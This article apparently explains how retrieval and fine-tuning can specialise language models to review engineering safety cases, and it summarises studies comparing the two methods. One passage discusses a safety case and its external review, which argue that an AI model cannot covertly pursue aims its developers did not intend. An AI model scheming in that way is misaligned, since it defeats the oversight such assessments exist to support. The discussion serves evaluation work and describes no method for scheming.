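# Retrieval and fine-tuning for language models that review safety cases

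## Safety cases, their review, and two ways to specialise a language model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers prepare one for a system such as railway signalling or a medical device, and an independent reviewer must then decide whether the argument is sound. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, automotive, nuclear, air, medical, oil and gas, and defence among the fields that use safety cases. Safety cases are one type of assurance case; other types address security or reliability.

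Review is slow and needs experts, so researchers have started trying large language models for the task. These programs are trained on huge amounts of text and respond to a written instruction (the prompt) with text. A general-purpose model has a broad engineering vocabulary but no particular training in review. Researchers have proposed two main ways to specialise it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, leaving the model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples.

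### A small safety case for an infusion pump

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a programmed rate, and too much or too little of the drug can seriously harm the patient. In 2014 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case when they seek clearance for a new pump. The case should contain claims about the pump, evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claims.

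An author can write the argument as ordinary prose, but readers of prose easily lose track of which evidence supports which claim. Many authors therefore draw the argument as a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains it. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which briefly describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which is a pointer to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the author has deliberately left it unsupported.

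Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, wrote a GSN case for an imaginary pump. Cut down to five elements and reworded a little, part of it looks like this:

- G1 (top goal): The pump is safe for use on patients.
  - S1 (strategy): Argue over each hazard to safe operation.
    - G2 (goal): The pump adequately guards against underinfusion, where the battery dies and the patient gets too little of the drug.
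      - Sn1 (solution): Test results in which the alarms start between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery dies.
    - G3 (undeveloped goal): The pump adequately guards against overinfusion, where the patient gets too much.

The lines in the drawing represent the claims that the test results are enough to establish G2, and that G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1. SCSC states explicitly that putting an argument into GSN does nothing to make it true.

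Weinstock and Goodenough point out that older batteries lose power faster. Suppose the laboratory ran every test with new ones. The results in Sn1 would then be perfectly correct, and G2 could still be false for a pump that has spent four years on a ward. A reason of this kind to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference is called a defeater. This one is an undercutting defeater, because it leaves the evidence standing and attacks the step from evidence to claim. A rebutting defeater would contradict the claim head-on, for instance with an incident report about a pump that shut down without warning. (SCSC uses the two terms in slightly different senses in different parts of its standard and has promised to sort this out in the next version. Anyone who sorts defeaters into types for a training set will need to pick one.)

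A second weakness is that ten minutes may not be long enough for a busy nurse to reach the pump and plug it in, even if the tests include old batteries. The nurse may also not hear the alarm. Weinstock and Goodenough use these concerns to show how a pump can meet its stated safety requirement while the hazard behind the requirement remains. Their full version has separate goals for the warning interval and for whether staff will notice the alarm.

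The pump has become a stock example in this literature. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) also uses a pump case and names the same two hazards. Public pump cases may well be in the training data of current models, so a good review of one is weaker evidence of skill than a good review of an unpublished case.

### Who reviews, and in what order

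*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the organisation that builds the system prepares the safety case and reviews it first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. The reviewer's role is more formal in railways, where the European software standard, EN 50716, calls for an assessor who is independent of everyone with a role in the project. *Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments* (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes the assessor's job as a high-level judgement of whether the developers have followed the standard with competent people and enough rigour.

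Much of that job consists of compliance checks, each to establish whether the documents meet one stated requirement. In argument review, the reviewer judges whether the evidence and reasoning are enough to support the conclusion. The pump's documents might satisfy every clause on battery testing even though the argument for G2 is weak. Bolton and colleagues trained their model on compliance questions, and a gain on those may not carry over to argument review.

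SCSC recommends four steps for argument review, adapted from a process that Tim Kelly of the University of York published in 2007. The steps are in order of difficulty and also of necessity, so a reviewer who gets stuck at one step may have little reason to start on the next.

The first step is argument comprehension, in which the reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. A GSN diagram should make this easy, but reviewers without one too often have to reconstruct the argument from a large pile of documents, which SCSC calls "industrial archaeology".

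Well-formedness checks concern structure alone. The reviewer looks for circular support, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role. In the pump case, the reviewer would raise G3 here. How much it matters depends on timing, since gaps are acceptable in an early draft but not in a final submission. These checks are simple enough that SCSC expects software tools to do some of them.

The reviewer next checks expressive sufficiency, which is whether the author has written down enough for others to follow the argument. G1 covers "patients" without specifying which ones or where. A reviewer might refuse to continue until the author adds context, for example that the patients are adults on a general ward rather than newborns in intensive care.

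The last step, argument criticism and defeat, is the hard one. Safety arguments are inductive, so their premises can make the conclusion probable but never certain, and the reviewer has to judge whether they make it probable enough. SCSC suggests looking at six attributes:

- coverage: whether the evidence addresses the whole conclusion, or only some of the known hazards;
- dependency: whether two apparently separate lines of evidence rest on the same flawed model;
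- definition: whether the claim is so narrow that it has no practical use ("The system is safe on Tuesdays");
- directness: whether the evidence is about the product, or only about the process that produced it;
- relevance: whether, for example, the tests used an earlier version of the software;
- robustness: whether the system meets its target comfortably, or would miss it after a small change in the evidence.

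SCSC refers to "at least" four steps and then describes a fifth, auditing the evidence. In an audit, the reviewer confirms that each cited item exists and supports the claim above it, and considers facts the case leaves out. The FDA does some of this when it compares a pump's safety case with postmarket data, the record of how devices already on sale have performed. A model that works from the prompt alone cannot do the audit because it lacks the documents the case cites.

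All this takes a long time, largely because safety cases are so large. The case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to figures that Yu and colleagues cite. At an average of only 25 pages each, those documents would come to about 10,000 pages. Even for the toy pump, Weinstock and Goodenough lacked the resources to write the complete case they had planned, so they covered only how a caregiver programs the pump. The drawing for that one part was still too big to read easily on a very large sheet of paper.

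Reviewers also tend to know the system less well than the author does, and authors skip steps that seem obvious to them. SCSC reports that because of this and the archaeology, whole rounds of comments can be about presentation before anyone gets to the substance.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

RAG is mainly a response to the volume problem. A March 2026 version of the British government's *AI Insights* guidance describes the basic method. The builder first splits every document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists go into a database designed for fast similarity search.

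When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the database returns the chunks whose numbers lie closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors q and x:

sim(q, x) = (q · x) / (|q| |x|)

A value near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction.

Embeddings handle paraphrase well. A search for "battery exhaustion" can return a passage about a pump that stopped when its power ran out, even though the two share almost no words. Embeddings are less reliable for exact labels, such as a hazard number or a clause of a standard, so many systems also run a keyword search. The usual method, BM25, scores a chunk higher the more often it contains the question's words, gives rare words extra weight, and corrects for the chunk's length.

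Bolton and colleagues combine the two scores in a weighted sum:

score = a × dense + (1 − a) × keyword

Here "dense" is the embedding similarity and "keyword" is the BM25 score, which the system first rescales because raw BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit. The system sets a to 0.75, so a chunk with a dense score of 0.80 and a keyword score of 0.40 gets 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. A chunk with a dense score of 0.60 would need a perfect keyword score of 1.00 to match that. At this setting, similarity in meaning affects the ranking more than keywords do, and an exact match on a clause number mostly decides between chunks that were already close.

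The ten best chunks go to a reranker, another model that takes the question and one chunk together as input. The first search compared lists of numbers computed separately for each. Reranking is more accurate but much slower, so it makes sense to run it on ten chunks rather than ten thousand. Bolton and colleagues keep the best four. They run the whole search over two collections, the project's own documents and the standard. A template then combines the question and the remaining chunks into a prompt, which the language model uses to write an answer.

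Any of these stages can go wrong. In the pump example, suppose page 3 of the test report records that the alarm started 12 minutes before shutdown, while an appendix records that all the batteries were new. A search on "does the battery alarm give enough warning?" will probably find page 3, but it may well miss the appendix and fill the remaining places with distractors, irrelevant chunks that happen to mention alarms. The model then has a favourable test result and no sign that the batteries were all new. A search on the age of the test batteries would have found the appendix, but somebody has to think of running it.

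A newer variant, agentic RAG, is meant to address this by letting the model search repeatedly. The model drafts an answer, looks for gaps in it, and issues a more specific query. This is closer to how a human reviewer follows a reference from one document to the next. *AI Insights* warns that agentic RAG costs more, is harder to debug, and can fall into loops that reinforce an early mistake.

### How fine-tuning works

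The basic form is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs an input x, such as an extract from a safety case with an instruction to review it, with a target y, the review that an expert wrote. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour and that the formula calls θ, so as to reduce this loss:

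L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token in the expert's review, given everything before it. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one given 0.1 adds about 2.30. The optimiser repeats this calculation over all the examples, shifting the weights a little each time.

The loss measures resemblance to the expert's text. If the verdict of a 300-token review depends on a single word, "sufficient" or "insufficient", that word contributes only one of the 300 terms summed in the loss. A model can therefore greatly reduce its loss by learning the tone, layout and stock phrases of expert reviews while its verdicts hardly improve. Any test of a fine-tuned reviewer has to distinguish better verdicts from closer imitation of style.

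Updating every weight of a large model is expensive. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap alternative that leaves the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix W it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses

W + BA

in place of W. If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million values. At rank 8, B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096, which makes 2 × 4096 × 8 = 65,536 trained values, one for every 256 in the original. B normally starts at zero, so the model begins training with exactly its old behaviour. The saving has a price. The product BA can only change W along eight independent directions, however much data there is. Whether eight are enough depends on how far the new task lies from what the model could already do.

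The training data matters at least as much as the method. One option is domain text, such as standards, hazard analyses and accident reports. A model trained to predict the next token of these documents learns the vocabulary of the field and some of its facts. The other option is labelled reviews, each of which pairs a document with an expert's judgement of it. Only labelled reviews contain examples of the task itself, such as an assessor's reasons for rejecting a piece of evidence. However, each one takes hours of an expert's time, whereas domain text already exists in bulk. People sometimes describe both kinds of training as "fine-tuning on safety data", as if they were interchangeable.

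### What each method should do for a reviewer

The usual argument for retrieval is that it supplies current facts with their sources. When a standard changes, the owner of a RAG system replaces a file, whereas the owner of a fine-tuned model may have to train it again. An assessor can also check the passage behind an answer, which matters a great deal where a regulator may ask for the grounds of a decision. However, Bolton and colleagues add that plain RAG has trouble keeping this trail of evidence clear and telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

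Fine-tuning is supposed to teach the model how to weigh evidence, when to call an argument insufficient, and how to set out a finding. Bolton and colleagues wanted it partly to teach the model to ignore bad search results and use good ones properly. They also list the risks. The model may overfit, memorising its examples without learning anything general, or it may lose abilities it had before (catastrophic forgetting). It may also come to rely more on what it learned in training than on the passages in its prompt. Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning is designed to solve this problem by including retrieved passages in the training examples.

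If these accounts are right, the two methods should help at different points of a review. The table gives a hypothesis to test against the evidence.

| Step | Expected help from retrieval | Expected help from fine-tuning on labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | Some, when the argument is scattered over many documents | Little, since general models can already follow structured text |
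| Well-formedness | Almost none | Little, since an ordinary program can do much of the work |
| Expressive sufficiency | Finds definitions and context that the author left in another document | Conveys how much explanation experts insist on |
| Argument criticism and defeat | Finds facts that contradict a claim, such as incident reports | Conveys which doubts are serious and how to state them |
| Auditing the evidence | Indispensable | Little without the documents |

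The fourth row is the most interesting. SCSC observes that a critic can, in theory, always find some extra fact that undercuts an inductive argument, so reviewers need judgement about which ones to pursue. Language models generate objections easily, but deciding which to drop is harder, and expert labels look like a plausible way to teach this. Labels could also teach a model to write comments that authors find useful. For example, SCSC advises reviewers to write "lack of coverage" rather than "insufficient argument" when coverage is the problem.

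It is less clear which method would lead a model to think of old batteries. SCSC treats the search for missing facts as one of the most difficult parts of the work, because noticing that something is absent takes extensive knowledge of the domain. Retrieval can help where someone has already recorded the concern. For example, the FDA's guidance on pumps has tables of known hazards and their causes, including a user not noticing that the battery is low and a user muffling the pump's speaker. With either entry in its prompt, a model would need little more to construct a defeater of G2. A new kind of system has no such tables, so a model reviewing one has to rely on whatever it has learned about how arguments fail in general.

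### Measuring agreement with experts

Tests of these ideas compare a model's judgements with those of experts, and simple percentages of agreement can flatter the model badly. The standard correction is kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for less agreement than chance would produce.

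Suppose an expert and a model each judge 100 claims, each accept 80 of them, and give the same verdict on 84. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the claims by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, well below the raw agreement of 84%. A model that accepted every claim would agree with the expert on 80% of them but have a kappa of 0. When raters use a scale instead of a yes or no, a weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

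Kappa measures only agreement, so if the expert and the model both overlook the new batteries in the pump's test report, their judgements count as a match.

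## Reviewing safety cases with prompts alone

Retrieval and fine-tuning both take money and effort, so each has to beat a general-purpose model with only a good prompt. Yu and colleagues tested that baseline by giving published assurance cases to four general-purpose models, prompting them to review the cases, and rating the results by hand. They say they were the first to use language models to automate the review of assurance cases.

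### Four cases, three kinds of prompt, 960 reviews

Yu and colleagues took five cases from the research literature, all written by people in GSN. Three are about cars: a lane management system, a highly automated driving system, and the part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving software that predicts where other road users will go. The other two are a safety case for a patient-controlled analgesia pump, which infuses pain relief on demand, and a security case for instant-messaging server software. All five are small, with 24 to 76 elements each. The models reviewed four of the cases, and the other served as a worked example. The models received each case as structured text instead of a drawing.

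Each prompt contained an explanation of GSN, the text of one case, and one of the four review steps in SCSC's standard. The model had to score the case on that step from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed) and justify any score other than 1. Four cases and four steps make 16 prompts, and Yu and colleagues wrote each in three styles. The first style (zero-shot prompting) contained only the material described above. The second added step-by-step instructions (chain-of-thought prompting). The third kept those instructions and added a worked example, the fifth case with a human's review of it.

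For argument comprehension and expressive sufficiency, the instructions set three subtasks, in order: name the element with a problem, explain why it is a problem, and suggest a fix. The model writes its answers in a fixed notation such as Issue(G3, …). For well-formedness, it must also list every label in the case and mark the repeats. For argument criticism, it works from SCSC's six attributes and finishes by writing defeaters, each tied to the element it attacks. Yu and colleagues adapted this scheme from a code-review system that used a fine-tuned model, but they did no fine-tuning themselves.

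The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every prompt five times, because its answers to the same prompt can vary. That makes 16 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 960 reviews.

Two co-authors, each with at least five years in software engineering, scored a sample of the reviews and agreed on guidelines. One of them then scored all 960 reviews for informativeness (how concrete its explanations are), coherence (how free it is of false or invented statements) and usefulness (how much it would help the argument's author). Each scale runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

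### What the instructions improved

The table gives each model's average over the three measures.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step instructions | Instructions and a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the instructions, which account for 0.90 of DeepSeek-R1's total improvement of 0.97. The mean score across the four models fell from 3.23 to 2.28 with the instructions, and was 2.29 when the example was added. These figures hardly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the style with the worked example is the best of the three. The example made GPT-4o worse, and a difference of 0.07 between two sets of 80 reviews, all scored by one person, is too small to mean much.

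Examples may still help. No model received the example without the instructions, so the example may help in the same way the instructions do. Yu and colleagues also picked their example at random and acknowledge that a different one might have changed the results.

The average hides large differences between the three measures. Here are the same scores, averaged over the four models and split by measure:

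| Measure | Plain prompt | Step-by-step instructions | Instructions and a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 3.19 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Coherence | 2.56 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| Usefulness | 3.92 | 3.01 | 3.12 |

More than half of the improvement is in informativeness. This was almost guaranteed, because a model that follows the instructions has to name an element, explain the fault and propose a fix, which makes the review informative more or less by definition. Coherence barely changed, and GPT-4.1 scored about 2.2 on it with every style of prompt, so its longer, more detailed reviews were no more truthful than its vague ones. Usefulness rose by almost a full point, but only to the middle of the scale.

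The instructions also made some models miss errors. With the plain prompt, three of the models noticed elements that broke GSN's labelling conventions, such as a context whose label did not begin with C, but they sometimes stopped reporting these elements when given the instructions. This is probably because they focused on the problems listed in the instructions and overlooked others.

Fine-tuning is partly meant to teach a model how to set out a finding, but a page of instructions already does much of that without any labelled reviews. A fair test therefore has to compare the fine-tuned model with the same model under good instructions. If a fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 2.45 on this scale, it would do much better than the plain prompt (3.59) but slightly worse than the instructions alone (2.33). The room for improvement is in usefulness and coherence, so a fine-tuned model that improved only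 in informativeness would have learned something a prompt can supply without training.

### The scores the models gave

Besides writing the reviews that people rated, the models scored the cases themselves. Their average scores were all near the middle of the scale, between 2.5 and 3.75, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the lowest. But the models agreed with each other about as often as they would have by chance. Yu and colleagues computed Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, for each review step and each style of prompt. The twelve values run from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of them are negative.

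Two features of the test lower kappa. Ordinary Fleiss' kappa ignores how close two scores are, so it counts a 2 and a 3 as a disagreement. And when most scores fall in the middle of the scale, raters agree fairly often by chance, which makes a high kappa hard to get. Yu and colleagues also point out that some disagreement is normal among human raters. Still, a kappa around zero gives an assessor no reason to prefer one model's ranking of the cases to another's.

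The scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-4.1 scored the same cases more harshly with the instructions, giving an average of 3.25 compared with 2.61 with the plain prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also became harsher. Models told to list problems seem to find some and then mark the case down for them. It would be unwise to use these scores to decide whether a case passes, even if the accompanying comments are useful.

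### A good finding and an error in the pump case

The analgesia pump's case covers some of the same hazards as the toy pump case in the previous section. It also has a clerical error, because two different goals are labeled G3. The goal that the design mitigates overinfusion is undeveloped, while the one for underinfusion has further goals and evidence beneath it.

Given the instructions and the worked example, DeepSeek-R1 reported that the overinfusion goal had no supporting evidence or argument. It suggested adding pump test results, hazard analysis reports or clinical validation data. The finding and the suggestions are correct, and an author could act on them. But the gap was easy to find, because the case itself marks the goal as undeveloped.

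Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same kind of prompt and reported that both G3s lacked support, but the G3 about underinfusion does have support. An author who trusted the comment would search for evidence that the case already contains, and a regulator who trusted it might reject a sound part of the argument. Yu and colleagues attribute the error to the duplicated label. If they are right, renumbering the elements beforehand would have prevented it.

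When GPT-4.1 reviewed the same case for well-formedness, it listed every duplicate label from G3 to G7. Across the whole study, the models reliably found at least half of the duplicates but not always all of them, and they missed some of the undeveloped goals in the pump and messaging cases. Duplicate labels and undeveloped goals are the closest thing the study has to ground truth, since anyone can verify them by looking at the diagram.

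Argument criticism is harder to judge. In the Apollo case, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that two goals, labelled G6.5 and G6.6, both rest on one set of operational testing logs. Its defeater was that if the logs do not cover both design and operation comprehensively, they may not support both goals. Spotting the shared evidence is useful, and SCSC's "dependency" attribute is about much the same worry. But the "if" leaves all the work to the reader. Almost any evidence is inadequate if it turns out not to be comprehensive, and the model had no logs to look at. (Yu and colleagues call this a rebuttal, though by the definitions used here it is an undercutting defeater.)

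*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026), a review by humans, shows what a stronger objection looks like. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise is that people under the company's normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. DeepMind would have to answer this objection because it cites a real event that anyone can look up, rather than a hypothetical one. The review took six people about four person-months for a single case, which partly explains the interest in automating the job.

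### Documents the model has not seen

Reviews of expressive sufficiency, which check whether the author has written down enough, were the least useful, and this is the result that bears most clearly on retrieval. With the two longer prompts, their usefulness score (lower is better) averaged 3.44 across the four models, compared with 3.24 for argument criticism, 3.21 for argument comprehension and 2.38 for well-formedness.

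Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness to missing documents. The safety cases cited documents that were not public, so the models never received them and reported the references as vague or incomplete. These comments don't help an engineer who has the documents.

The explanation is plausible, but the gap is small. Results were only 0.2 points worse on expressive sufficiency than on argument criticism, and GPT-4o with the instructions alone did better on expressive sufficiency. Missing documents probably hurt argument criticism too, judging by the Apollo logs.

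Whether such a comment counts as an error also depends on who is reading. Yu and colleagues had in mind the people who wrote the case, who already know what the documents contain. An outside reviewer, like the model, may not have seen them. Barrett and colleagues had no access to DeepMind's hazard analyses or to a description of the system that the case covers. They reported this as a gap, wrote that they could not tell whether the documents existed, and recommended that reviewers obtain them. They then did their own analysis of how harm might come about. A model can also usefully report that it has not seen a document, but if it calls that document vague, it is guessing about something it has never read.

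That suggests a much simpler remedy than retrieval. The prompt could state that the cited documents exist and instruct the model to list the ones it would need and what it would check in each. Yu and colleagues did not test this, but it should remove many of the false alarms, and the list could also serve as a set of search queries. It would not settle whether the Apollo logs cover both design and operation, because that requires a person or a model to read them.

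Yu and colleagues plan an agent that would do the reading itself, using RAG to fetch context and improving its review over several rounds with a human in the loop. As of December 2026, they do not seem to have published results from it. Their study therefore gives a reason to expect retrieval to help with review, but does not measure whether it does.

### How far the baseline can be trusted

The most serious limit is that Yu and colleagues had no list of the real faults in each safety case, because companies keep most cases and their reviews private. They therefore could not compute how many faults the models missed. A rater may give a good score to a fluent review with five sensible points without knowing that it missed a sixth, more important fault. They also had no case known to be sound, so they could not measure how often the models object to a good argument.

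One person scored everything, so nobody knows how closely a second expert would have agreed. The fixed notation usually showed which reviews came from the longer prompts, so the scoring is unlikely to have been blind, and some of the measured gain may reflect a preference for tidy reviews. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) had already examined earlier work on language models and assurance cases and concluded that more research is needed to determine whether the models are fit for such work.

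The cases are also smaller than those that overwhelm human reviewers. Even the largest, with 76 elements, fits easily into a prompt. Three of the five had been public since 2019 or earlier, well before any of the models' training data ends. Yu and colleagues included newer cases such as Apollo to reduce the risk that the models had already seen them, but accept that some risk remains.

All four models date from May 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The closest thing to a repeat is a practice at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes alongside a model. In 2026 Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the alignment part of Claude Opus 4.7's system card, which covers roughly whether the model behaves as its developers intend, to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model it had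 chosen not to release. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Mythos Preview's objections were that the assessment had been put together under time pressure, that questions about Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested remained open, and that the evidence from internal use was thinner than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed. An Anthropic system card from May 2026 also has a section for this kind of review.

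These objections are better than the one about the Apollo logs because they are specific to this assessment. Mythos Preview also wrote that the draft disclosed the concerns that had received the most attention inside the company, according to the passage quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. It could only know that from material outside the draft, which the models in the 2025 study lacked. But this is one review with no score, and it covered an alignment assessment, not a safety case. The reviewer also came from the same developer as the model under review. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this problem for the next model in the series, noting that agreement among evaluators from one model family may only reflect shared assumptions.

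Newer models may also need the step-by-step instructions less. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes guidance that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5, and that users should consider removing old instructions if the model does better without them. The lost labelling errors in the 2025 study may reflect the same effect. A new test of retrieval or fine-tuning would therefore need to run both a plain prompt and a detailed one on the same model as baselines, because the detailed prompt may no longer be the stronger one.

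## Retrieval against fine-tuning in tests of factual knowledge

No one appears to have compared retrieval with fine-tuning on the review of safety cases. The direct comparisons come from question answering, where researchers count how many factual questions a model answers correctly. They are relevant because missing facts were part of the trouble in Yu and colleagues' experiment, where the models had never seen the documents that the safety cases cited.

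### Old facts and new ones

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues ran one of the first comparisons, using three open models with 7 billion weights each. To test knowledge of facts the models had probably seen in training, they used multiple-choice questions on anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. To test knowledge of new facts, they collected Wikipedia articles about US events from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote four questions about each passage and picked the two most specific, and 910 questions remained after a manual check. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

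Both methods used the same Wikipedia text. Retrieval added up to five passages to the prompt, while fine-tuning trained the model on the text without labelled examples.

On the old facts, retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of the 30 combinations of model, subject and prompt style. In anatomy, for example, Mistral 7B scored 55.6% unaided, 57.0% after training and 68.1% with retrieval. The differences were much larger on the new facts:

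| Model | Unaided | Retrieval | Training on the passages | Training on paraphrases | Paraphrase training and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

After training on the passages, Llama 2 did worse than guessing. All three models did better with retrieval alone than with retrieval and training together.

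The test favours retrieval in one respect, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the database and the search only had to find that passage. The number of passages in the prompt also affected scores unpredictably. In anatomy, Mistral scored 61.5% with one passage, 68.1% with two and 63.0% with three. But neither point comes close to explaining a gap of 37 points on new facts.

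### Why a fact has to appear in many wordings

Ovadia and colleagues noticed that the training loss dropped sharply after each pass through the text, which suggests that the models were memorising sentences. A model that memorises a sentence may still be unable to use the fact in it. Earlier research had found, for example, that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A". Ovadia and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 paraphrase every passage ten times, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. They hypothesise that a model learns a new fact only if its training text states the fact in many different ways.

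Even when trained on paraphrases, Mistral gained about 11 points, compared with 39 from retrieval. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to train a model on a safety file, because the file may state an important fact only once. Its owner would have to generate the paraphrases and check that none changed a safety claim.

The fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sell have the same weakness. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used them to train five larger models on question-and-answer pairs about recent news, invented people, changed medical guidelines and renamed software functions. After 30 passes through the training data, the OpenAI models could repeat nearly all the answers about news and people. On reworded questions, GPT-4o got only 56% right for news and 19% for people, although the smaller GPT-4o mini got 98% and 89%.

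Across all five models, accuracy on the altered questions averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for updated ones. These averages are much lower because of the two Google models, which barely learned even the training questions. The three OpenAI models averaged 73% on reworded questions about news and 48% on those about people.

The trained models were worse at using facts than at repeating them. GPT-4o learned that someone called Zihipel weighs 189 pounds, then answered "No" when asked whether Zihipel weighs more than 150. A more worrying example came from the medical guidelines, which had raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 for healthy adults. The trained model gave the new age when asked for it directly, but it recommended the vaccine for a healthy 72-year-old because she was over 60. A model trained on a revised safety standard could make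 the same mistake, reciting the new clause while applying the old one. Wu and colleagues did not test retrieval on these questions, so it is unclear how much better retrieval would have done.

### Rare facts, and what training can destroy

A project's own documents contain facts that hardly anyone has written about. The closest public equivalent is a set of questions about obscure people and things. *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2024) reports how twelve models with 80 million to 11 billion weights answered them. The researchers measured obscurity by Wikipedia page views and used a language model to write the training questions and answers from the relevant Wikipedia summaries.

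On one of the three question sets, Mistral 7B scored 21.5% unaided, 30.7% after fine-tuning and 80.3% with retrieval. Retrieval helped most with the least-viewed subjects. The 80.3% score depends on an ideal search that always returns the right summary. With a real embedding search that returned one passage, search errors lowered the score by about 20 points to 60.1%, which was still about twice the fine-tuned score.

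Adding fine-tuning to ideal retrieval raised the score in 20 of 21 comparisons for the seven models of up to 3 billion weights, but lowered it in 10 of 15 for the five larger models. Presumably, the larger models already read passages well enough that fine-tuning was more likely to harm that ability than improve it.

The effect of fine-tuning on a model's use of retrieved text depends on the training method. StableLM2, a model with 1.6 billion weights, scored 76.1% with retrieval before any training. It scored 82.1% after training with a memory-saving version of LoRA, but 32.5% after training that updated every weight, even though the latter had taught it slightly more facts, as measured without retrieval. Soudani and colleagues suggest that LoRA preserves the model's ability to reason from its prompt. Reviewing safety cases constantly requires that ability, so a test of a fine-tuned reviewer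 should check that it can still reason from a document it has never seen.

### Technical documents

The gains from fine-tuning and retrieval sometimes add up. In *RAG vs Fine-tuning*, Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024) generated questions and answers about agriculture from PDF documents, and found that fine-tuning raised accuracy by over 6 percentage points and retrieval raised it by 5 more. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model used information from several regions to answer location-specific questions, and the similarity of its answers to the reference answers rose from 47% to 72%. The combination may have worked better here than for Ovadia and colleagues because Balaguer and colleagues trained on questions and answers, which are closer to the test than raw text is. But Soudani and colleagues also trained on questions and answers, with mixed results.

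Building codes are closer to safety standards. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering*, Aqib, Hamza and colleagues (2025) derived 1,436 questions from the National Building Code of Canada, each with an answer and the passage that supports it. They compared six search methods, and the best was Elasticsearch, a search engine that ranks passages with BM25 after reducing words to their root forms. This fits the earlier point that keyword search works well for exact terms. Fine-tuning on the code also improved the models' answers, and they recommend combining it with retrieval. However, they compared search methods with each other and models before and after training, so their results do not show whether retrieval or fine-tuning contributes more.

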